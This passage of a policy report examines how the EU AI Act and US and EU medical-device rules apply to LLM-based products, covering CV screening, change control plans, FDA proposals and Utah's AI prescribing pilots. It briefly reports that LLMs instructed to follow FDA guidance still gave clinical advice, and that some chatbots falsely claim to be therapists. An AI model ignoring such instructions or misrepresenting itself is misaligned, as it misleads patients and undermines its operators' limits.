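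National authorities check systems after release. The Commission's AI Office does this instead if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, with exceptions such as regulated products. The AI Office would therefore check a CV tool developed by the LLM's supplier, while a national authority would check the small firm's tool.

### The LLM as a converter of CVs into data

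Suppose that the firm also sells a simpler program. The LLM reads each CV and fills in a database with fields for degrees, languages and years of experience, which recruiters can search. It gives no scores. The program is part of recruitment, but Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system on the list if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

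- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The converter has a good claim to the exemption. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's draft also exempts a system that organises information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. This mistake matters little, because meeting one condition is enough and both can apply to work done before the assessment begins.

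The exemption depends on how the converter's output is used. If the firm connects the converter to a conventional model that ranks applicants, the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system. The exemption covers only parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This is sensible because, in the experiments on hybrid systems, errors in the extracted fields changed a conventional model's results. An employer that buys the converter and links it to another company's ranking model has probably created a high-risk system of its own.

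Even a plain database can affect who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 of them have at least five years of experience. The LLM records fewer than five years for 3 per cent of these 400, perhaps because they set out their careers in an unusual format. A recruiter who searches for five years or more will not see those 12 applicants and has no reason to look for them. The Commission would deny the exemption to a system that filters out or hides documents, but here the recruiter applies the filter and the LLM supplies the wrong value. The draft does not discuss such errors. The exemption is safest where the LLM converts documents accurately, but the Act does not require an exempt provider to measure or demonstrate that accuracy.

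A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or interests. Copying "six years as a nurse" from a CV into a field is not profiling, because it involves no evaluation. If the firm adds a field for "leadership potential" or "likely to leave within a year", the LLM has to infer something about the applicant, and the converter becomes high-risk. A field for "seniority" is harder to classify, because copying a job title is clerical but deciding whether a "project lead" at a four-person company counts as senior is an assessment. With an LLM, adding such a field may take only one more line in the prompt.

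The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before release, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can ask for this record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

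### How responsibility moves along the supply chain

The software firm is the provider of the CV-screening tool from the start, because it built a new system on a rented model. Under Article 25, other companies become providers later if they put their name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modify such a system, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changed purposes expressly includes general-purpose systems.

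If an employer subscribes to the supplier's chatbot, writes standing instructions for ranking applicants and has its staff paste in every CV, it has probably given the chatbot a new purpose and taken on all of a provider's duties, including the tests. It is much less clear whether the same applies to a manager who asks the chatbot once which of three applicants looks best. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

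A company that takes over these duties needs help from the original provider. Under the amended Article 25, that provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This obligation doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion therefore keeps the supplier's chatbot out of the high-risk class and also removes the supplier's duty to cooperate. An employer that ignores the exclusion must meet the requirements alone. It probably couldn't, and would then have to stop using the chatbot for this purpose.

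The small firm is in a better position, since it rents the model for its product openly. It and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply. Since 2026 the Act has allowed fines for breaching these duties to cooperate. It does not require the supplier to keep a model version available or announce changes in advance, so the firm has to negotiate such terms, probably with a far larger company.

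### New prompts and new model versions

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change to the prompt may or may not meet this definition:

- If the firm corrects a spelling mistake in the tool's instructions, a few scores may change. The correction is not a substantial modification if the tool still meets all the requirements.
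- If the firm tells the LLM to prefer applicants without gaps in their careers, the tool may start to disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. That could affect compliance.
- If the firm tells the LLM to assess current employees for promotion, it changes the intended purpose, even if the edit is only a few words long.

A new model version replaces the part of the tool that evaluates CVs, so the firm must test the tool to know whether it still complies. The safest course is to plan for such changes in the first assessment. The plan could state which parts may change, how many new CVs the firm will test the tool on after each change and what result the tool must reach. A new version that passed would then be a planned change. The Act expressly allows changes determined in advance for systems that continue to learn after release. An LLM that its supplier replaces twice a year does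 not learn in this sense, but the Act's general definition of "substantial modification" also excludes planned changes.

It is still unclear how detailed such a plan must be. A plan consisting only of "We will update the model from time to time" would make the rule meaningless, but a firm cannot list every future edit. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and medical-device law already offers an example to follow for such plans. A plan will not help, however, if the supplier changes the model without telling the firm.

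### Timetable and standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

| Date | What begins to apply |
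|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Systems already on the market on the relevant date in 2027 or 2028 do not have to meet the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption favours conventional models because a provider can leave a conventional scoring model unchanged for years, while the provider of an LLM application may lose the exemption when its supplier retires a model version. The LLM application's provider may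 also put off useful improvements to keep the exemption.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general terms into specific requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard was published before any standard for measured performance.

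By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Open-ended models and rules based on use

Supporters of the Act's structure can point out that the harm usually depends on the use. The same LLM may write a birthday poem or reject a nurse's job application, and only the second use calls for a test on job applications. The company that builds the screening tool knows the job, the customers and the consequences of a mistake, which the LLM's supplier does not. The Act's rules for models cover dangers that are present in every use, such as help with cyberattacks. Legislators evidently still think this division works. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) stressed that the changes Parliament approved that year, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions,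 kept the risk-based approach.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that legislators had designed their rules for conventional models. Under the Council's proposal, almost every large generative model would have been high-risk, because someone could use it for at least one purpose listed as high-risk. Its developer would have had to assess the risks of every such use, which Hacker and colleagues considered practically impossible. They proposed minimum duties for all large models, high-risk duties only for concrete high-risk uses, and a duty to cooperate along the supply chain. The final Act includes all three in some form, so it addresses much of their criticism.

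*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) raised a more basic objection. Generative systems have no specific context or conditions of use, and a great many people can use them for very different purposes, so a provider cannot fully describe the risks in advance. The manager who asks a chatbot about three applicants is one example. If thousands of managers do the same, the chatbot may influence more careers than any registered screening tool, although nobody has tested it for that purpose.

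The Commission's draft is meant to close this gap by treating broadly advertised chatbots as high-risk, but that brings back the problem that Hacker and colleagues described. A more practical approach would be to look at how people use a chatbot. A supplier that found many users ranking job applicants could test the chatbot for that use or make it refuse such requests. The rules for models require developers of the largest ones to assess systemic risks, but a modest bias in hiring advice may not count as one. For a product with a defined job, such as the CV tool, sorting by use works well even if the product contains an LLM.

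### The missing performance test

Nessler and colleagues objected that, under the draft Act, an assessment could create trust without showing that a system works. They wanted every conformity assessment to include the defined domain, risk-based thresholds and random-sample test that TÜV Austria now uses. Articles 9 and 10 of the final text come close to some of this by requiring thresholds set in advance and representative test data. But they do not require random sampling, new data after development has ended or any allowance for chance, and the provider chooses the threshold.

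The Act has good reason not to prescribe one sample size or error rate, because it covers fields as different as border control, exams and water supply. Such details belong in technical standards, which experts can revise as methods improve. But the Act could still set principles for every field, such as a rule that test data must have played no part in development, which would suit conventional models and LLM applications equally well. Until the standards exist, providers have to decide for themselves what a sufficient test is, and for most uses on the Act's list nobody checks their decision before release.

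Another reply is that the right answers are in dispute for some high-risk uses. There is no objective record of which rejected applicants would have done well in a job, so a statistical test of the CV tool can show only how often its results match the panel's. The firm can still test, without a panel, whether the tool treats equivalent applications differently, for example after a change of name or format.

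### The cost of the high-risk duties

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the opposite side, for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave more time. The small software firm's obligations support this criticism. Besides testing its tool, the firm needs risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, a quality management system, registration and monitoring after release. It must prepare for all this before most of the standards exist. In the amending regulation, the European Union concedes that the burden has been heavier than expected, and blames late standards and late preparations by the member states.

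The costs also do not always match the danger. A tool that helps a bakery choose between 20 applicants counts as high-risk, while the insurer's sorter, which may wrongly delay payment to thousands of people, does not. Every closed list will produce such mismatches. Judging each system's risk separately would be fairer but much less predictable for companies.

Defenders of the duties can reply that applicants cannot protect themselves. A rejected applicant sees one decision, often without reasons, and cannot tell whether the tool rejects people with foreign degrees twice as often as others. Only someone with many applications and access to the tool can find out, and the provider is best placed to do it. The legislators also let small companies use simplified documentation and, in many cases, a simpler quality management system.

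Raposo's criticism is compatible with that of Nessler and colleagues. An authority could ask the small firm for fewer documents and one good test on several hundred new applications, with results for each group of applicants. That might cost the firm less than the present duties, and its customers would learn more. The firm would still need to provide some documentation, because customers also need to know which version it tested and on whose applications.

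## Medical devices in the United States and Europe

The small firm that sells the CV-screening tool may itself declare that the tool meets the law, but the maker of a medical device that could seriously harm patients usually has to convince an outside body first. This is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and a notified body in Europe. The EU AI Act treats a device containing AI as high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval. Both the FDA and notified bodies start from the purpose that the maker states for the device.

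### Evidence for one purpose

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* describes three routes to market. In the 510(k) route, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

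IntuitionLabs' list of landmarks includes LumineticsCore, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The maker of such a device can specify exactly which patients, camera and disease it is for, and then compare the device's results with those of specialists. The main measures are sensitivity, the share of ill patients the device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

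Suppose a maker photographs 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 200 have the disease, and the device detects 180 of them, a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent. If the required sensitivity was 85 per cent, a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 per cent would detect at least 180 with a probability of about 0.03, so the device passes at the usual significance level of 0.05. The maker would repeat the calculation for specificity with the 800 patients who don't have the disease. TÜV Austria uses essentially the same method.

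Some devices have no such study, since a technical comparison with the older device may be enough in the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs notes that the depth of clinical evidence persistently lags behind the growing number of devices.

### Advice from a chatbot that is not a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Congress excluded decision-support software from this definition if it works with medical information, does not analyse medical images or signals, and gives recommendations to health professionals who can review the basis for each one themselves. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients is not excluded.

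The FDA updated its guidance on how it applies this exclusion on 6 January 2026. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the cancer researcher Bill Lotter identified two uses in radiology for which the FDA had reversed its 2022 position. The change could allow wider use of LLMs in radiology without a device review.

A general chatbot is outside the system because its supplier does not offer it for medical purposes. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether two popular LLMs would nevertheless give the kind of advice for which a device needs authorisation. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's guidance and presented them with a range of clinical scenarios. Both models still readily gave such advice.

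The researchers were trying to induce such answers, so their result does not measure how often ordinary users receive them. The models are also two years old. But the study gives reason to doubt that a supplier can keep a chatbot from acting as a medical device by adding a sentence to its instructions. Suppose a user writes that her father is sweating and has chest pain. Telling her to call an ambulance is first aid that anyone might give. If the chatbot goes on to name a likely diagnosis, a drug and a dose, it is doing the work of a decision-support device, regardless of its terms of service. A supplier who wanted to rely on an instruction against this would have to measure how often the model fails to follow it.

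A rule based on stated purpose works well for the retina reader because the device can do nothing else. A general LLM, however, can be used for purposes its supplier excludes. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that suppliers say their models should not be used for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them that way. Comparing a chatbot to a medical textbook, which no regulator approves, is a weak defense of the present rule because a chatbot, unlike a textbook, applies its text to a particular patient's age, symptoms and drugs.

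A product's stated purpose can affect how it is regulated, even when its data are plainly medical. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom began using generative AI to turn data from its non-prescription glucose sensors into personal wellness advice. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said that this needed no submission to the FDA. Luis Gil Abinader of the patients' group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. A regulator could hardly review how a general LLM handles every illness, but it could review how the LLM handles a few common and dangerous situations, such as chest pain or thoughts of suicide.

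### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, an LLM product with a stated medical purpose, gives doctors and other health professionals recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. In April 2025 the German technology association VDE (2025) announced that Prof. Valmed was the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support that a notified body had certified in class IIb.

European law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For a class IIb device, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system and examines technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation. The certificate therefore covers the product, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

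The maker narrowed the task by restricting the users to professionals, who can recognise some mistakes and remain responsible for the patient. It also has the software search medical sources instead of relying on what the LLM learned in training. SAP's *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a sales listing, names guidelines, research and other medical literature as sources. If a doctor asks about the dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys, the answer should come from a passage the doctor can check.

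These restrictions make the product easier to test than a public chatbot. A tester could have specialists judge its answers to a random sample of questions that doctors have asked. But doctors can still describe any patient in any words, the software may retrieve the wrong passage, and the LLM may overlook an exception in the right one. The sources also change, so a product that froze its guidelines to keep its test results stable would soon give outdated advice.

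The public accounts of the certification focus on the development process. According to heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, a testing company called AIQ supplied tools, developed the software to meet the regulations, and used an "AI quality stack" to ensure security, transparency and reliability. A hospital would also want to know how many questions the testers asked, how many answers were dangerously wrong and what limit the maker had set, and it cannot learn these things from a description of the quality process.

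The claims about being first also come from interested parties. VDE's experts had worked on the product. Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* goes further than VDE and claims a world first for any LLM. Hardian Health is a consultancy that advises device makers on regulation. A notified body did accept an LLM product that writes free text about a wide range of illnesses, so the European procedure can accommodate such products, but an outsider cannot judge how demanding the test was.

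### Has the FDA authorised an LLM?

In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a diabetes app that it said uses "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) matched the announcement to a clearance dated 23 December 2025. But in the second half of 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device with generative AI.

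The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app does not mention an LLM. It describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". Patients with type 2 diabetes use the Conversation Service to report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by voice or text. A doctor first enters a treatment plan with a starting dose, a maximum dose and rules for changing the dose. The app then calculates each new dose from these rules and the patient's reports. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the LLM handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The spokesperson and the company may therefore both be right if the department counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function.

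UpDoc is a hybrid system like the one the insurer could build for its claims. Its LLM cannot invent a dose, but it can pass a wrong number to the algorithm that calculates the dose. Suppose the doctor's plan raises the dose by 10 per cent when the average of three morning readings exceeds 130. A patient who takes 20 units reports 118, 124 and 121, an average of 121, so the dose should stay the same. If the LLM records 118 as 180, the average becomes 142 and the algorithm, though working correctly, raises the dose to 22 units. By default, the app limits each adjustment to 20 per cent, so this error alone could not raise the dose above 24 units. The app also stops and refers patients to medical help if they report a symptom that the plan does not cover.

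The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their data. No clinical testing took place, but UpDoc provided software and cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The decision summary gives no error rate for spoken or written entries, although conversation is one of the main differences from the older device. That rate would be the most useful figure to publish, because the product's risk comes largely from recording numbers incorrectly.

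Other companies are further from the market. The FDA has granted breakthrough status to tools that draft chest X-ray reports. This status gives a promising device closer attention during development. Through its TEMPO pilot, the FDA also lets some companies collect data from real use before authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

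### How a predetermined change control plan works

UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker change a device after release without asking the FDA again. TÜV Austria requires a further audit for even a small update to a certified model. The FDA instead reviews the rules for future updates together with the first version:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make.
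2. For each one, it assesses the risks and specifies the tests and the results that the changed device must achieve.
3. The FDA reviews the plan and clears it with the device.
4. After release, the maker makes a listed change and runs the tests.
5. If the device passes, the maker documents the change, informs users and releases the new version.
6. If a change deviates from the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must submit a new notification.

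In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) warns that a maker who omits a required notification breaks the law. The decision summary refers to six categories of change to UpDoc but lists only five: default values and definitions, references to insulin products, additional dosing features, the design of the app, and new ways to enter data. Within these limits, the maker may add Spanish or a connection to another glucose sensor.

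The tests suit ordinary software. Every automated test must pass, the dose calculation must remain deterministic, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. A program that copies readings from a sensor can meet this standard, because an engineer can inspect the code and a correct conversion stays correct. An LLM that listens to patients could record 300 randomly chosen statements correctly and still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, a patient who makes four entries a day would have about 15 wrong entries a year.

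### A plan for a rented LLM

The five categories do not explicitly include a new language model. If UpDoc's supplier replaced the model, UpDoc would have to decide whether the change fitted the plan and, if not, whether it needed a new submission. Suppose another maker rents an LLM that turns patients' statements into numbers, and the supplier releases a new version every few months. The maker wants to include these replacements in its plan from the start.

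The first obstacle is describing the change. A maker that retrains its own model for reading retinal photographs can state that it will add photographs from two more hospitals and keep everything else the same. A maker that rents a language model usually learns only that there is a new version. It cannot limit what the supplier changes, so its plan must rely entirely on testing the new version.

Requiring every test to pass would be too strict. Suppose the maker has a fixed set of 1,000 statements, all of which the old version records correctly because the developers rewrote the instructions until it did. A new version that is right 99.5 per cent of the time would have only a 0.7 per cent chance (0.995^1000) of getting them all right. The maker would reject almost every new version, including many that are better than the old one on statements outside the set.

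A statistical threshold is more realistic. The plan could require evidence, at the 0.05 level, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. With 1,000 new statements, the new version passes if it makes at most four mistakes. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, it has a 44 per cent chance of passing. With 2,000 statements, the limit is 12 mistakes, and a version with the same error rate has about a 79 per cent chance of passing. As in any such test, the maker needs new statements for each version.

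The average can also conceal changes that matter to patients. Let b be the number of statements that only the old version gets right and c the number that only the new version gets right. With n statements in total, the two quantities of interest are

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

share of results that became right or wrong = (b + c) / n

If b is 30, c is 40 and n is 1,000, the new version is one percentage point more accurate, but 30 of the 70 changed results are worse. If most of those 30 come from patients with a strong accent, those patients are worse off even though overall accuracy has improved. The plan should therefore set limits for important groups as well as for the total.

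If the device holds conversations, the plan should also include conversational tests, because tests that use only complete instructions can miss differences between models. In experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, performance dropped more in conversation for the older GPT-4o than for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Timing is the other difficulty. If the supplier announces a new version and keeps the old one available for six months, the maker can test the new one and switch if it passes. If it fails, the maker has the rest of the six months to rewrite its instructions, find another model or withdraw the device. If the supplier changes the model without notice, patients use the new version before anybody has tested it. The maker therefore needs a contract that guarantees fixed versions and a long notice period, unless it runs an open model itself.

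### The FDA's search for a method

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 and discussed generative AI devices from design through use. In an executive summary, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate such products. The second meeting, in November 2025, covered digital devices for mental health. MedTech Dive reports that experts there worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support. The researcher William Agnew told the committee that nearly a quarter of LLM users in one study had used an LLM for their mental health, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

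On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). On the page that introduces the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports hundreds of responses in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

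Generative devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and give different answers to similar prompts. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that they may change when someone updates the underlying model. There may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment" inspired by doctors' exams and supervised practice. The device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have to show good results in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. The amount of evidence required would depend on the medical importance of the device's task and on how independently it acts.

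The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An exam can cover a small part of medicine because a person who answers difficult questions well can normally also answer easy ones, and will not change an answer because of a typing error in the question. The experiments on prompts found that this cannot be assumed of LLMs. An LLM may also have been trained on a public benchmark. The clinical stage is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, provided that it uses new patients from the population the device is for.

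For models that device makers rent from a supplier, the FDA proposes a master file, in which the supplier could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model. The FDA could then use that information when reviewing a device built on the model. Drug regulators already do something similar for the makers of capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This division makes sense because the supplier knows how it trained the model and the device maker knows the patients. But suppliers that earn little from medicine may see no reason to take part.

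The FDA is also considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including monitoring of the underlying model. This would suit products that change often. But patients would bear more of the risk while evidence accumulates, and their safety would depend heavily on how quickly monitoring detects problems.

### Approval by stages in Utah

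The state of Utah has put a version of this idea into practice. In October 2026 it let the company Nolla Health begin issuing first prescriptions for acne by AI, through an app that costs from $4.99 a month according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The app serves adults with acne that is not severe and offers only creams and other treatments for the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

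| Stage | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Checks prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Remainder of the year | Checks a sample every week |

The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical data to choose from treatment pathways approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology does not mention an LLM. Nolla may use one for part of the process, but the system resembles a conventional classifier because it has a short list of possible outputs. The pilot is therefore better evidence about staged approval than about LLMs.

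Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Clinicians who see a recommendation before making a decision may accept one they would not have chosen alone, so this agreement can make a system look better than it is. A stricter test would have the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two.

The first stage protects its patients well but gives only a rough estimate of performance. If the physician rejected 4 of 100 prescriptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rejection rate would be about 1 to 10 per cent. With 20 rejections among 500, it would be about 2.5 to 6 per cent. Reaching the 100th patient does not show that the system is good enough. To show that, someone has to set a maximum rejection rate beforehand and keep the system at its current stage until it meets the limit.

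The weekly sample has to catch any later decline. Suppose the app issues 400 prescriptions a week, 4 per cent of them unsuitable, and a physician checks 20. An alarm set at three or more unsuitable prescriptions would go off in about 4 per cent of weeks even without a decline. If an update raised the share of unsuitable prescriptions to 10 per cent, the alarm would have a 32 per cent chance of going off each week. It would take three weeks on average to go off, and the app would issue more than 120 unsuitable prescriptions in that time. This may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for insulin. Returning the app to the first stage after every major update could avoid much of the delay.

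Utah's approval is also narrower than it may seem to patients. The state's agreement with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and is expressly not an endorsement of the product. Nolla may not exclude its liability for harm in its terms of service, and all parties must sign any change to the methods and safety rules in its proposal. Federal law still applies, so the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

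In an earlier pilot, Utah allowed the company Doctronic in January 2026 to use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Nolla worked with the board before launching.

On 24 November Utah published a draft law that would replace such individual agreements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI by when a professional reviews the result. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before a professional has looked at the result. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a professional's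 evaluation of the particular output for the particular patient. Nolla's app would probably count as assistive for its first 100 patients and as autonomous by the third stage, when most prescriptions receive no individual check, even though its software and stated purpose would stay the same.
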